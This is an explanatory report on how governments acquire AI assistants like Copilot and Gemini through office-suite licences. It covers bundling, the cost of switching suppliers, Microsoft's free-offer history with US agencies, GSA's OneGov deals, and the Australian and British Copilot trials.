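# AI Inside Government Office Software: Lock-in, Bargaining Power and Auditing

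## How AI reaches government through software it already rents

A productivity suite is a package of office programs (email, documents, spreadsheets, meetings, file storage) that an organisation rents per user from one company. The two main suites are Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, and public bodies in the United States, Britain, Australia and much of Europe use them for their daily work. Microsoft has built an AI assistant called Copilot into its suite, and Google has built one called Gemini into its own. AI that reaches people as a feature of software with other purposes is called embedded AI.

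A department can acquire embedded AI without writing a specification for an AI system or comparing bids for one, because the assistant comes with a software agreement that the department renews or amends. If the department bought an AI system separately, it could set conditions at the start, while several suppliers still wanted the contract. With embedded AI, it raises those conditions late and only with the suite vendor, whose product already holds its files. How much this weakens the department depends partly on its contracts and partly on the numbers involved.

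### How a public body buys office software

Large Microsoft customers usually buy under the Enterprise Agreement, which Microsoft designed for organisations that will commit to at least three years. In return, they get a discount and some protection against price rises during the term, according to *What is a Microsoft Enterprise Agreement* by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. Government bodies qualify with 250 users or devices, half the threshold for companies, according to Microsoft's *Licensing agreements*. Only resellers authorised by Microsoft, known as licensing solution providers, may sell under the agreement.

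Many governments negotiate a single software agreement for all their agencies. In February 2026 Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced a five-year agreement with Microsoft that starts on 1 July and caps price increases. The agency would not disclose the cap, calling it commercially confidential, according to iTnews' *DTA signs sixth iteration of Microsoft licensing deal*. The Australian government negotiated the previous agreement in 2019, before Copilot existed, for an initial term of three years, according to iTnews' *Government's Microsoft sourcing deal hits $954m*. It was still running in early 2026, and its cost had passed A$1.2 billion as more agencies joined and prices rose.

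Britain's central purchasing body, Crown Commercial Service, negotiated a five-year memorandum with Microsoft that took effect on 1 November 2024. The memorandum gives public bodies better prices, but each must still run its own lawful procurement. Crown Commercial Service also organises group competitions, in which resellers bid for the orders of many bodies at once. These competitions can reduce resellers' margins, but they do not make Microsoft compete with Google, because every bidder is selling the same company's product.

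The General Services Administration (GSA) is the central negotiator in the United States. GSA (2025) announced discounts on Microsoft 365, Copilot and Microsoft's cloud services, and a no-cost Copilot offer for some agencies. According to *Microsoft 365 Copilot, Azure Cloud Services, and Dynamics 365 Procurement*, a guide from the reseller Carahsoft, an agency had to opt in by 30 September 2026 and buy through a GSA Schedule contract, a standing contract with pre-agreed terms, to use the deal.

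### Four ways for AI to enter the agreement

The easiest route is an update to software the customer already has, which requires signing nothing new. Microsoft offers a basic assistant, Copilot Chat, at no additional cost with an eligible subscription, and in September 2025 it began putting the assistant inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and OneNote. The in-app assistant is off by default for US government customers, according to *Advancing Microsoft 365 Government* (carolinestanford, 2025) on Microsoft's public-sector blog. Someone in the agency, probably an IT administrator rather than a procurement officer, has to turn it on. The free version also draws on limited sources when it creates content, namely the web and files that the user points to in the prompt (Microsoft, 2025).

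An agency that wants an assistant to work across its own files and email needs Microsoft 365 Copilot, a paid add-on. *Microsoft 365 Copilot GCC*, a listing by the reseller Secureframe, gives a list price of $30 per user per month for US government customers. At that price, 10,000 users would cost $3.6 million a year before discounts, which an agency would have to justify in its budget. Of all the routes, this is the closest to buying AI itself. Australian agencies may buy Copilot under the new agreement, but an official told iTnews that they do not have to buy it with any other product.

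When an AI assistant comes as part of a more expensive package, buying it is less clearly a separate decision. Bundling means selling several products together, or adding one to another, so that buying them separately costs more or is impossible. Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* (2026) announced E7, a package for companies, at $99 per user per month. It combines the previous top package, E5, with Copilot, a set of identity tools called Entra Suite, and Agent 365, a console for managing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of several steps). SAMexpert's *Understanding Microsoft 365 E7 Licensing* (2026) lists the separate prices as $60, $30, $12 and $15, or $117 in all. The package saves about 15 percent overall, but it can reduce the effective price of Copilot by much more. A company that wants everything except Copilot would pay $87 for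 the other three parts. E7 would add Copilot for $12 more, so a rival assistant has to beat a price of $12 rather than $30.

Microsoft announced the US government counterpart, G7, on 15 September 2026, with sales to begin on 1 October. It is for customers in the Government Community Cloud, one of the separate environments that Microsoft runs for American public bodies. G7 builds on the older G5 package and Entra Suite and adds Copilot (Jamison, 2026, *Microsoft 365 G7 Launches for Government Community Cloud*). Two weeks before sales were due to begin, Microsoft had not disclosed a price (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft to Deliver M365 G7 for Government Users on Oct. 1*), so agencies planning their budgets could not yet work out what Copilot would cost within the package.

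Google went further and removed the choice on 15 January 2025, when it put Gemini into the Business and Enterprise plans of Workspace and stopped selling it as an add-on (Google, 2025). *Google Workspace enables the future of AI-powered work for every business* (Dischler, 2025) gives the example of a customer who had paid $32 per user per month for the Business Standard plan with Gemini and would now pay $14, $2 more than the plan had cost without Gemini. *Google fully details 2025 Workspace price increase* (9to5Google) lists the increases in monthly per-user prices on annual plans as $6 to $7, $12 to $14 and $18 to $22. Existing customers moved to the new prices from 17 March 2025 or at their next renewal.

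Customers who had been paying for Gemini got a large price cut. Everyone else's price rose by roughly a sixth or more, for a product they had so far chosen not to buy. On the Business Standard figures, Google loses $18 for each user who had the add-on and gains $2 for each who did not, so at list prices it comes out ahead if fewer than one user in ten was paying for Gemini. Dischler's post suggests that few were, since it cites more than 100,000 customers using generative AI, compared with more than 10 million businesses on Workspace. The comparison is rough because these figures count customers rather than users, and large customers may have been keener. Large public bodies also tend to negotiate their own prices. But the change applied to the Enterprise plans too, and customers who don't use Gemini still pay the higher price.

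Microsoft's price rise of 1 July 2026 is a milder case. It covers the government packages G3 and G5 but not the $30 Copilot add-on. Microsoft (2026) justified the rise partly by the addition of Copilot Chat, though most of the new features concern security and device management. Customers on multi-year agreements keep their old price until renewal but receive the new features as they roll out, so a public body halfway through its term may use them for months or years before its price goes up. Federal rules slow the rise for American agencies by capping it at 10 percent a year. Office 365 E3 for a more restricted government cloud, for example, goes from $29.90 to $32.89 in 2026 and to $33.80 in 2027, according to Apex Digital's *More Microsoft 365 Licensing Changes for 2026*. The discounts that GSA negotiated are percentages, and for purchases after 1 July they apply to the new list price,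 so agencies with a discount still pay more.

### Who has a contract with whom

Up to four parties are involved in providing an AI assistant in an official's office software. The model supplier makes the AI model, the suite vendor builds it into the office programs, the reseller takes the order, and the agency pays. In Workspace, Google is both model supplier and suite vendor. Copilot runs on other companies' models, and in March 2026 Microsoft announced that it would offer Anthropic's Claude alongside OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with Microsoft rather than with the agency, which has no say in those arrangements.

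Whether the agency has a contract with the suite vendor depends on the country, and in Australia it does. Under Digital Transformation Agency (2026) guidance, each agency first decides, through a procurement, that Microsoft offers the best value, and then goes through a reseller "to contract with Microsoft" under the national agreement. That agreement includes terms on liability and the handling of government data. The official panel of resellers has only one member, the Australian company Data#3.

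An American agency may have a contract only with the reseller, with the maker's licence terms attached, which leaves the legal link to the maker open to dispute. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, bought a licence for Avue Technologies' software from a reseller, under a GSA Schedule contract that incorporated Avue's licence agreement. Avue claimed that the government had broken the agreement, but the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals dismissed the claims for lack of privity (a direct contractual relationship), as Whitcomb Law's *Avue v. HHS* reports. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held in March 2024 that a non-frivolous allegation of a contract with the government is enough to give the board jurisdiction, according to Crowell & Moring's *Just Trust Me on This* (2024). The board can therefore hear a maker's claim on that basis, but the maker must still prove that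 the contract exists.

Avue, a maker, sued an agency. An agency trying to hold a maker to a promise would probably face the same problem in reverse. Its clear claim is against the reseller, which cannot change how a model behaves.

A government can therefore bind the model supplier only if every contract in the chain carries its condition. Governments usually do this with a flow-down clause, which requires a contractor to impose a term on its own suppliers. An agency can write one into its contract with the reseller, but Microsoft has to accept the term from the reseller, and OpenAI or Anthropic has to accept it from Microsoft. If Microsoft or the model supplier refuses, the agency must give up either the condition or the product.

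### What lock-in is worth to the vendor

Doing without the product is expensive. A buyer's switching cost is the full cost of moving to another supplier, including migrating files and mailboxes, retraining staff, and losing or rebuilding links to other systems. A buyer is locked in when this cost is high enough that the supplier can raise the price or worsen the terms without losing the buyer.

Suppose a rival offers an equally good suite at a price of c dollars per user per month. The agency has N users, the contract runs for T months, and moving would cost S in total. If the agency leaves, it pays N × T × c, plus S. If it stays with an incumbent who charges p dollars more than the rival, it pays N × T × (c + p). Staying costs no more than leaving as long as

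p ≤ S / (N × T).

A hypothetical agency has 10,000 users, a 36-month contract and a switching cost of $6 million. That cost works out to about $16.67 per user per month over the contract's 360,000 user-months. If the agency looks only at cost, it will renew even when the incumbent charges up to $16.67 more per user per month than an equally good competitor. The incumbent could therefore add an AI assistant to the suite and raise the monthly price for every user by $2, or by $12, without losing the agency.

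The formula applies to terms as well as price. If the agency values the right to see the model's test results at $3 per user per month, and the rival grants that right, the incumbent can refuse it and still charge $13.67 more than the rival. This may be the formula's more important use for a government that cares how a model behaves, because a vendor's refusal to disclose information is not listed on the invoice.

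This calculation gives a ceiling on the premium, not a forecast. An agency that expects to stay with the new supplier for two terms can spread the $6 million over 72 months, which halves the premium to $8.33. A rival may offer to pay for part of the migration. A price cap of the Australian kind limits how far the vendor can use its advantage until the agreement ends, and vendors compete harder for new customers. Switching costs can also rise during the contract, and embedded AI adds a new source of them. Jamison reports that agencies with G7 can build their own agents and connect Copilot to other approved systems. If rebuilding those elsewhere would cost $1.2 million, the ceiling in the example rises from $16.67 to $20.

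Buying as one government does not by itself change the result, because doubling the users usually roughly doubles the migration work, so S/N stays about the same. A central negotiator helps by putting more of the vendor's revenue at stake in one negotiation. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, a review of Australia's agreements with single sellers, including Microsoft, credited them with A$1.6 billion in discounts between 2019 and 2024. That figure is hard to interpret because discounts are measured from list prices, which the seller sets.

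### The further hurdle for a rival assistant

An agency could avoid the migration by keeping its suite and buying only the assistant from another vendor. But the built-in assistant often costs nothing extra, so an outside one is worth buying only if its advantage over the built-in one is worth its full price. A rival suite only has to be better value than the incumbent's. At an illustrative $20 per user per month, an outside assistant for 10,000 users would cost $7.2 million over 36 months. If the agency values its advantage at $15 per user per month, it should turn the product down even though it is better, because the improvement is worth less than the price.

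Copilot gets an agency's data and each user's access permissions through a layer that Microsoft calls Work IQ. Since 16 June 2026, Microsoft has charged customers by use when a third-party agent draws on Microsoft 365 data through Work IQ, with a variable amount for queries, depending on their complexity, and a small fixed amount for each action (Microsoft, 2026). The existing licence covers Microsoft's own pre-built Copilot agents (schneider.im, *Microsoft Work IQ API*). The charge makes a rival assistant more expensive to use, but there are reasons for it other than keeping rivals out. It also applies to agents that customers build themselves, and answering the queries uses Microsoft's computers.

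How hard it is for a competitor to win an agency's business depends on how the agency got its AI. Copilot Chat is free but can't search the agency's files, and the Copilot that can is a $30 add-on, which leaves a competitor some room to compete. Since 2025, Google's plans have included an assistant that can search the agency's files at no extra charge. Copilot also comes on those terms for an agency that has already paid for G7 or has taken the no-cost federal offer. UK competition authorities have taken an interest in how Microsoft sells its business software.

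### The case for buying AI inside the suite

The embedded route can still make sense, because public bodies need approved cloud services for their files and the office suites have already been through the approvals. Microsoft aligns its Government Community Cloud with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, and with separate standards for criminal justice and tax data. In a more restricted environment for regulated agencies and contractors, Microsoft keeps Copilot's data in American data centres under screened American staff. A small AI company might need a lot of time and money to match that. New features may still need separate authorisation. Jamison reported that when Microsoft announced Agent 365 for government, some of its security and risk-management functions were still awaiting authorisation, although the basic tools for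 managing agents were to go on sale on 1 October.

The suite also manages sign-in and file permissions. Staff sign in once, and the assistant inherits their existing permissions. Dischler wrote that Gemini retrieves only data that the user has permission to access, and Copilot follows the same principle. An outside assistant would need an up-to-date copy of those permissions or a connection to the system that holds them. Inherited permissions protect files only if they were set correctly. If a personnel file has been open to the whole department for years without anyone noticing, the assistant will find it for anyone there who asks.

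Speed is a large part of the appeal. The Australian government could try Copilot with about 7,400 staff without a new tender because its existing agreement treated Copilot as an "additional product", according to iTnews. That seems sensible for a six-month trial, since a full tender could have taken longer than the trial. The argument is weaker for a permanent purchase, because a government also uses a tender to find out what else is on offer and what terms other suppliers would accept.

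Staff who already write in Word or Google Docs can use the assistant inside it without learning a new program, which should cut the cost of training. They still have to learn to recognise when the assistant is wrong. Under the new Australian agreement, Microsoft is contributing a training fund of A$1.55 million, which is less than A$9 for each of the roughly 180,000 licences that the government's reseller had sold under the previous agreement.

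### Three questions for every case

An agency may well judge that these advantages outweigh a weaker bargaining position. The first question is whether it made that judgment at all. To find out, one can ask whether it adopted the AI because officials had identified a need, because of the price, or because the feature was already in its software.

An agency's contract may include behaviour terms, which set out what a model must do, must refuse or may be used for. Without these terms, the suite vendor or the model supplier decides how the model behaves, and either may change the model during the agreement.

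What the agency can audit depends on transparency terms and the audit log. Transparency terms oblige a supplier to disclose documentation, changes, test results or incidents. The audit log records who did what in the system, including which files the AI read, and the agency depends on the suite vendor for that too.

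## Free offers to US federal agencies, from security tools to Copilot

In 2021 Microsoft gave US federal agencies a large free trial of new security tools in the office software they already rented, and in 2025 it did the same with Copilot. The security offer helps in judging the Copilot one because its free period ended years ago and former Microsoft salespeople have described who went on to pay.

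### The security upgrade of 2021

In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in late 2020, Russian state-sponsored hackers stole data from federal agencies, partly by exploiting a flaw in a Microsoft product. At the time, many federal employees used Microsoft's G3 package, which lacked security features that might have alerted their agencies to the intrusion. The G5 package had those features, but its retail price was nearly 60 percent higher. Some members of Congress accused Microsoft of charging extra for basic security.

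In November 2024, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published a reconstruction of Microsoft's response. It interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer, most of them anonymously. By their account, the White House wanted an initiative to announce at a cybersecurity summit in August 2021, and officials hoped Microsoft would add the advanced tools to the licences agencies already held. Microsoft would not do that permanently, but it offered the G5 security tools free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also pledged $150 million in technical services. Microsoft employees called this the White House Offer.

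A few months before the summit, Microsoft had announced a free year of Advanced Audit, a tool for detecting and investigating attacks. Fewer agencies took it up than the company had hoped, so it included consultants in the White House Offer. An agency with a free licence still has to install the software and retrain its staff, and the consultants did that work inside the agencies. This helped agencies that were short of technical staff, but it also raised their cost of switching to another supplier.

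The former salespeople said every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, later moved to G5 and began paying for it. The payments started when agreements came up for renewal in 2022 and 2023. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson who now works for the competitor Trellix, said many civilian agencies also upgraded.

A Microsoft vice-president had asked staff to forecast which customers would be paying for G5 when the offer ended. Salespeople also advised agencies to save money by cancelling rival security products that G5 duplicated. That was reasonable advice, since an agency has little reason to pay twice for the same function. But to go back to its old products when the free year ended, an agency would have had to buy and install them again. Sondhi said that an upgrade could typically displace half a dozen vendors or more, and executives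 at Trellix and another security company, Proofpoint, told ProPublica that they had lost federal business.

The former salespeople also expected Microsoft to earn money from Azure, its cloud platform, which charges for storage and computing power by use. Some of the Microsoft products that customers were likely to buy next ran on Azure, so an agency might end up paying usage charges on top of the licence fee.

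Steve Faehl, the security leader for Microsoft's federal business, told ProPublica that the company's only goal was to answer an urgent request from the administration. He said that agencies were free to use other vendors and that Microsoft had no guarantee they would buy the licences. In June 2024 Microsoft offered rural hospitals a free year of the private-sector equivalent of G5, which Faehl said was also at the White House's request.

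### Gifts and competition law

Federal agencies normally choose suppliers by competition, and federal rules restrict what they may accept from companies that want their business. For the consulting in the White House Offer, Microsoft signed agreements giving up any claim to payment, which the rules allow. It treated the offer's free software as a 100 percent discount on agencies' existing contracts. Faehl said that contract teams on both sides had reviewed the deals.

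James Nagle, a lawyer and former Army contracting official, thought the free software might break the rule against gratuities. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchasing, forbids employees to accept anything of value from a company seeking government business. Officials usually apply it to meals and tickets. Nagle compared the offer to a carmaker lending an agency a fleet for a year in the hope of selling it the cars. He knew of no case in which anyone had applied the rule this way. Another difficulty for his argument is that the benefit went to agencies, not to individual officials.

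The competition argument seems stronger. Christopher Sagers, a professor of antitrust law, said that Microsoft might have engaged in exclusionary conduct by making its product hard to remove before rivals could compete for the business. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University Law School, said that free services let agencies avoid a competition now but left them locked in for later ones. Microsoft replied that it had designed the offer to avoid antitrust problems.

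Microsoft first told ProPublica that the White House had reviewed the offer for such problems. Tim Wu, then the president's adviser on competition policy, denied this. He recalled telling Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, in a short, informal call that the White House could not approve anything on antitrust grounds. A Microsoft spokesperson then withdrew the original statement and said that the company had never asked for formal approval. The legality of the offer remains an open question, because the critics were giving opinions rather than reporting the decision of a court or regulator.

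### What auditors found about restrictive licences

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a wider version of the problem in *Cloud Computing* (2024). It studied six agencies and 11 of their technology investments, asking about restrictive licensing, meaning vendors' practices that limit, impede or prevent the use of software in the cloud. Five agencies had encountered it: the Departments of Justice, Transportation and Veterans Affairs, NASA, and the Social Security Administration. The Office of Personnel Management said it had not.

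Four of the five agencies reported higher costs. Three had to buy licences again to move software from their own machines to the cloud, and two faced extra fees for using a vendor's software on another company's cloud. Three agencies reported less choice of cloud provider or design, usually because a vendor required or encouraged them to run its software on its own cloud. None of the agencies that reported higher costs could say how much more they had paid. One had not tracked the extra cost, and another was still working it out with the vendor.

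One of GAO's findings applies closely to office software. Officials at some agencies said they were locked in to large cloud vendors, even though no contract term forbade them to leave, because they had configured their software for a particular provider and changing it would have cost too much.

The officials told GAO that they had met few instances of restrictive licensing and had not made it a priority, which is partly why none of the six agencies had guidance that fully addressed it. The agencies also had some success in avoiding it. All five affected agencies had cloud contracts with several providers, and one had negotiated other terms that offset the cost of buying licences again. GAO chose the agencies at random within three size groups, but six are too few to represent the whole government, and the study covered cloud software in general. It shows that lock-in occurs in federal computing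 but does not measure how much it costs or how common it is in office suites.

### The Copilot agreement of 2025

GSA negotiated its Microsoft discounts under a strategy called OneGov, which treats the federal government as one customer. In September 2025 GSA announced that customers with G5 could get Copilot free for up to 12 months, and that discounts on certain products would last up to 36 months. The agreement also gave agencies 20 percent off Azure and up to a year of free access to Dynamics 365, a set of programs for tasks such as customer service and supply-chain management.

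The earlier security offer had probably made this one more valuable to Microsoft. Many agencies had already moved to G5, so they qualified for Copilot without changing packages. Agencies still on G3 had to upgrade, and Microsoft took 70 percent off the price of upgrading to G5 for the rest of their current agreement. Free Copilot therefore gave them a reason to buy the more expensive suite, which Microsoft had struggled to sell before 2021.

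Copilot was free for "up to 12 months", but the free period ended at the next anniversary of the agency's agreement, according to Carahsoft's *Microsoft OneGov Portfolio Offer for Federal Government Purchase Guide*. On that wording, an agency that joined four months before its anniversary would get only four free months. The offer also covered only new purchases, so an agency that had already paid for some Copilot licences had to wait until its anniversary to move them to the new package.

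Microsoft also waived egress fees, which a cloud company charges when a customer moves data out of its data centres. Microsoft's *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* presented the waiver as a way to make collaboration between agencies easier. It should also reduce switching costs, since an agency leaving Azure must move its data. But the waiver applied only to some government-wide contracts, and egress fees are only part of the cost of moving.

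As in 2021, Microsoft included practical help, committing $20 million in support services and offering free workshops on reducing costs, partly by finding duplicate software. The workshops may well save agencies money. They also let Microsoft recommend that customers cancel competing products, as its salespeople did during the White House Offer.

GSA's summary of the OneGov programme mentions standard terms on support, patching and access controls, but the headline terms of the Microsoft agreement are about price. GSA covered how AI systems should behave in a separate contract clause.

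### Where the $3.1 billion came from

GSA estimated that the Microsoft agreement could save $3.1 billion in the first year, but its announcement did not show how it calculated that figure. Microsoft forecast more than $6 billion in value over three years. Carahsoft, which sells the products, later put the savings at over $1 billion without specifying a period.

Free Copilot can't account for the whole $3.1 billion first-year figure. A licence has a list price of $30 a month, or $360 a year, so a full year of Copilot for all of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees would be worth $1.26 billion. More than half of the first-year figure would still have to come from Azure, G5 and the other products.

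A year later, GSA credited the OneGov programme, across all its vendors, with nearly $1.7 billion in savings, $1.4 billion of it from AI tools, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026). That total is little more than half of what GSA had said the Microsoft agreement alone might save. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the "potential" savings presumably assumed that agencies would take up everything on offer. But even the lower figure may be too high if GSA measured savings from normal prices, because an agency that would never have paid $360 for Copilot doesn't save $360 by getting it free.

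### Nearly free offers from Microsoft's rivals

Microsoft was not the only company giving AI away. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all signed OneGov agreements before it, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft offers major discounts to government customers in latest ‘OneGov’ deal* (2025). The prices and original terms appear in GSA's *OneGov IT*, a catalogue of the available discounts:

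| Product | Promotional price | Original or listed expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | 30 September 2026 |
| OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 |
| Anthropic Claude | $1 per user | 30 September 2026 |
| xAI Grok | $0.42 per organisation | 14 March 2027 |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | 31 March 2027 |

These offers make it hard to argue that GSA favoured Microsoft. An agency could try several assistants for a few dollars, and Google also offered 67 percent off its productivity suite. The month before the Microsoft agreement, GSA had launched USAi, a service for agencies to explore and evaluate AI models. In 2021, by contrast, agencies had no comparable set of free security products from Microsoft's rivals, at least in ProPublica's account.

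The offers don't remove the worry about lock-in, because each company had the same reason to make one. A vendor can afford to lose money for a year if enough customers stay afterwards. In April 2026 ProPublica compared the OneGov prices with the White House Offer and advised agencies to be wary of free products. In a March 2026 paper, Tillipman argued that the low prices made the deals look safe while the real drawbacks, including weaker bargaining power, would come later (FedScoop, *OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026). She noted that the Federal Acquisition Regulation contains a warning about suppliers that price below cost to win a first contract.

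Microsoft could also combine Copilot with a discount on the office suite that agencies already used. OpenAI and Anthropic had no office suite to discount. Google had one, but a discount on it would mostly have benefited agencies willing to switch.

### What happened when the free year ended

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people, according to Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products. Her figures combine all the vendors, so they don't show how many agencies took Copilot. The 3.4 million are people with access to the tools, and far fewer may have used them. OpenAI separately reported more than a million users, but its figure includes state and local government as well as federal agencies.

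Smeltzer said in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) that some agencies used the offers to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA. This counts in the programme's favour, because agencies can use one company's promotional price to bargain with another. She also said that prices would eventually increase.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all continued to offer discounts, but on different terms. OpenAI replaced its $1 deal with a 50 percent discount on usage, which runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028 and has no minimum spend. It is also waiving a $15 monthly fee per user. Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month and then moved to a 40 percent discount on usage with no minimum spend, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). Google kept its $0.47 price and extended it twice, most recently to 28 February 2027,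 according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

Under usage pricing, agencies pay for the amount of text a model processes. This makes it easier to keep two assistants and compare them, since an agency doesn't have to buy every employee a full subscription to both. But the bill is harder to predict, and Wilkinson cites a warning from the research firm Forrester that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the cost. Copilot's per-user price is easier to budget for, though the agency also pays it for people who never open the program.

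Unlike Google, Microsoft did not extend its free offer. Agencies had to opt in by 30 September 2026, and those that did can get discounts in the second and third years. An agency that renews after 1 July 2026 may also face Microsoft's higher list price for G5 when its free Copilot ends. The IT company Daymark puts the increase for government plans at about 8 percent.

G7, the new package that includes Copilot, went on sale on 1 October, the day after the opt-in deadline. Microsoft had released it only in the Government Community Cloud, the least restricted of its government environments, according to *Microsoft 365 G7 Is Here. Mostly. Sort Of* (Miller, 2026). Customers in the more restricted GCC High and Defense Department environments still had to wait. The OneGov package of G5 and Copilot covered all three environments, so an agency in GCC High that had not joined could get neither the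 discount nor G7.

### What 10,000 users would cost

The price of G5 to a federal agency depends on its contract and cloud environment, but published figures allow an estimate. Cavallo's *How Microsoft's OneGov Makes Copilot Possible (and Affordable)* gives annual prices before the OneGov discounts of $644,040 for 1,000 G5 users and $369,430 for their Copilot licences, or $53.67 and $30.79 per user per month. Cavallo works for Planet Technologies, a Microsoft partner that sells Copilot services to agencies, so the article has a commercial purpose, but the discounts match those that Carahsoft lists.

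In the first year, an agency in the programme pays the normal price for G5 and nothing for Copilot. In the second year it gets 25 percent off G5 and 50 percent off Copilot, and in the third year 25 percent off both. The table applies these discounts to 10,000 users, with a full free year of Copilot and without the July 2026 price rise.

| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
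| Keep Copilot, with OneGov discounts | $6.44m | $6.68m | $7.60m | $20.72m |
| Drop Copilot after year 1, keep the G5 discount | $6.44m | $4.83m | $4.83m | $16.10m |
| Drop Copilot after year 1, lose the G5 discount | $6.44m | $6.44m | $6.44m | $19.32m |
| Buy both at normal prices throughout | $10.13m | $10.13m | $10.13m | $30.40m |

Keeping Copilot therefore adds $4.62 million over the second and third years, or $19.24 per user per month, if the agency would get the G5 discount without Copilot. But GSA described the discount as a blended one on a suite containing both products, so an agency that gave up Copilot might lose it. In that case Copilot would add only $1.40 million, or $5.82 per user per month. A rival assistant would then have to compete with a price of less than $6, even though Copilot's normal price is more than $30. An agency should find out whether it would lose the discount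 before it decides whether to keep Copilot.

The discounts also make the end of the free period easy to miss. The agency starts paying $1.85 million for Copilot in the second year, but its G5 bill falls by $1.61 million at the same time, so the total rises by less than 4 percent. By the end of month 36, its staff will have used Copilot for three years. If the discounts then end and the agency keeps both products, its annual bill will rise by one third, from $7.60 million to $10.13 million.

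If the July 2026 price rise added 8 percent to the G5 price from the second year, the agency would pay about $0.77 million more over the 36 months with the G5 discount, and about $1.03 million more without it. The cloud environment could affect the cost much more. Redress Compliance's *Why Government Licensing Demands a Dedicated Strategy* estimates that G5 costs $85 to $95 per user per month in GCC High. At those prices, 10,000 users would cost $30.6 million to $34.2 million for G5 alone over 36 months, before any discount.

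### Locked in, or satisfied?

Former Microsoft salespeople thought the White House Offer worked because it was hard for customers to leave. Two of them compared it to a drug dealer handing out free samples. Faehl said customers kept the tools because they performed well. The customers in the Defense Department all went on to pay, which is consistent with both explanations.

The best argument that lock-in explains the purchases is their timing. Agencies had refused to buy G5 for years because of its price and because they already had other vendors' security products, but they paid for it after Microsoft's consultants had installed it. Installation had made it harder to leave, but the SolarWinds attack had also shown agencies that their security was inadequate, and in May 2021 President Biden had ordered them to improve it. Agencies would also have learned something about the tools' quality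 from using them for a year. An agency might have bought G5 in 2022 for any of these reasons.

The salespeople's testimony is good evidence of what Microsoft intended, since they helped carry out the plan, but weaker evidence of why customers stayed. Sondhi, the most prominent of them, also now works for a competitor. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products before choosing G5, but it would not tell ProPublica which ones. John Sherman, its chief information officer at the time, said the department had no preference for Microsoft and knew the product worked. Without the test results, outsiders can't check whether G5 was better than the alternatives or just good enough that switching seemed pointless.

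Microsoft's security record gives some reason for doubt. In 2023 Chinese hackers exploited the company's lapses to get into the email accounts of senior US officials, and a federal review board blamed avoidable errors. In May 2024 two senators criticised the Defense Department for increasing its dependence on Microsoft anyway. The increase might be a sign of lock-in, but the department could reasonably have thought that other products had problems too, or that a single set of security tools was easier to manage.

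GAO's interviews are the most independent evidence that agencies can't easily leave a vendor, because the officials had no product to sell. But those officials were talking about cloud providers, and they could not quantify the restrictions they had met. An agency is locked in if it prefers a rival product but stays because of the cost of moving. To tell whether it is locked in or satisfied, it would need to compare the products on their merits and estimate that cost. The agencies GAO studied had often not analysed such costs, so many of them probably could not say whether they renewed because of lock-in or satisfaction.

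It is too early to tell for Copilot. Tillipman thinks the OneGov deals may not create the usual technical lock-in to one product, but that employees get used to an assistant and dislike losing it. This reluctance applies to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as much as to Copilot, and it is hard to distinguish from satisfaction, since people miss useful tools. The offers can also serve as trials. Geoffrey Sage, a procurement official at NASA, said they had helped his agency prove the value of AI.

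Copilot can also create technical lock-in through the agents that agencies build with it. Carahsoft advises agencies to use the second year to build reusable agents, including for staff without G5. It also recommends tracking active use, time saved and work quality, and using the results to decide how many licences to keep. An agency that does this and tests one of the cheap alternatives on the same tasks will have better evidence at renewal than the Defense Department has published about G5.

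## The Copilot trials in the British and Australian governments

The Australian and British governments have published the results of their Copilot trials, while the US Defense Department has not published its tests of G5. Australia's findings are in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024). Britain's largest trial covered 12 public bodies, and its results are in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Two of the 12 also published their own evaluations, the Department for Business and Trade in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026).

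| Trial | Period | Licences | How staff got them | Comparison with non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government | January to June 2024 | 5,765 or 7,769 | Volunteered, or their agency put them forward | None |
| UK cross-government | October to December 2024 | 20,000 | Through their departments | None |
| Business and Trade | October to December 2024 | 1,000 | About 70% volunteers, 30% random | Interviews and a few set tasks |
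| Work and Pensions | October 2024 to March 2025 | 3,549 | Volunteers and nominations, first come, first served | Survey of 2,535 non-users |

The Australian licence count is 5,765 in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Executive summary* and 7,769 in its *Appendix A*. The discrepancy matters little for the findings, which come mostly from surveys and focus groups.

### Why Australia tried Copilot

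Australia announced its trial on 16 November 2023, about two weeks after Copilot went on general sale. Chris Fechner, chief executive of the Digital Transformation Agency, told a Senate committee that Copilot was attractive because it extended the Microsoft 365 licences the public service already held, according to IDM's *DTA Reveals Early Insights from Government Copilot Trial*.

The Digital Transformation Agency chose Copilot partly because it had much the same features as other generative AI products and ran on the same models. Its other two reasons were advantages of the office suite: agencies could deploy Copilot quickly under the existing agreement, and it followed the file permissions they had already set. The Digital Transformation Agency conceded that other tools had some of the same advantages, but it wanted one that it could be confident of buying, deploying and securing on a short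 timetable.

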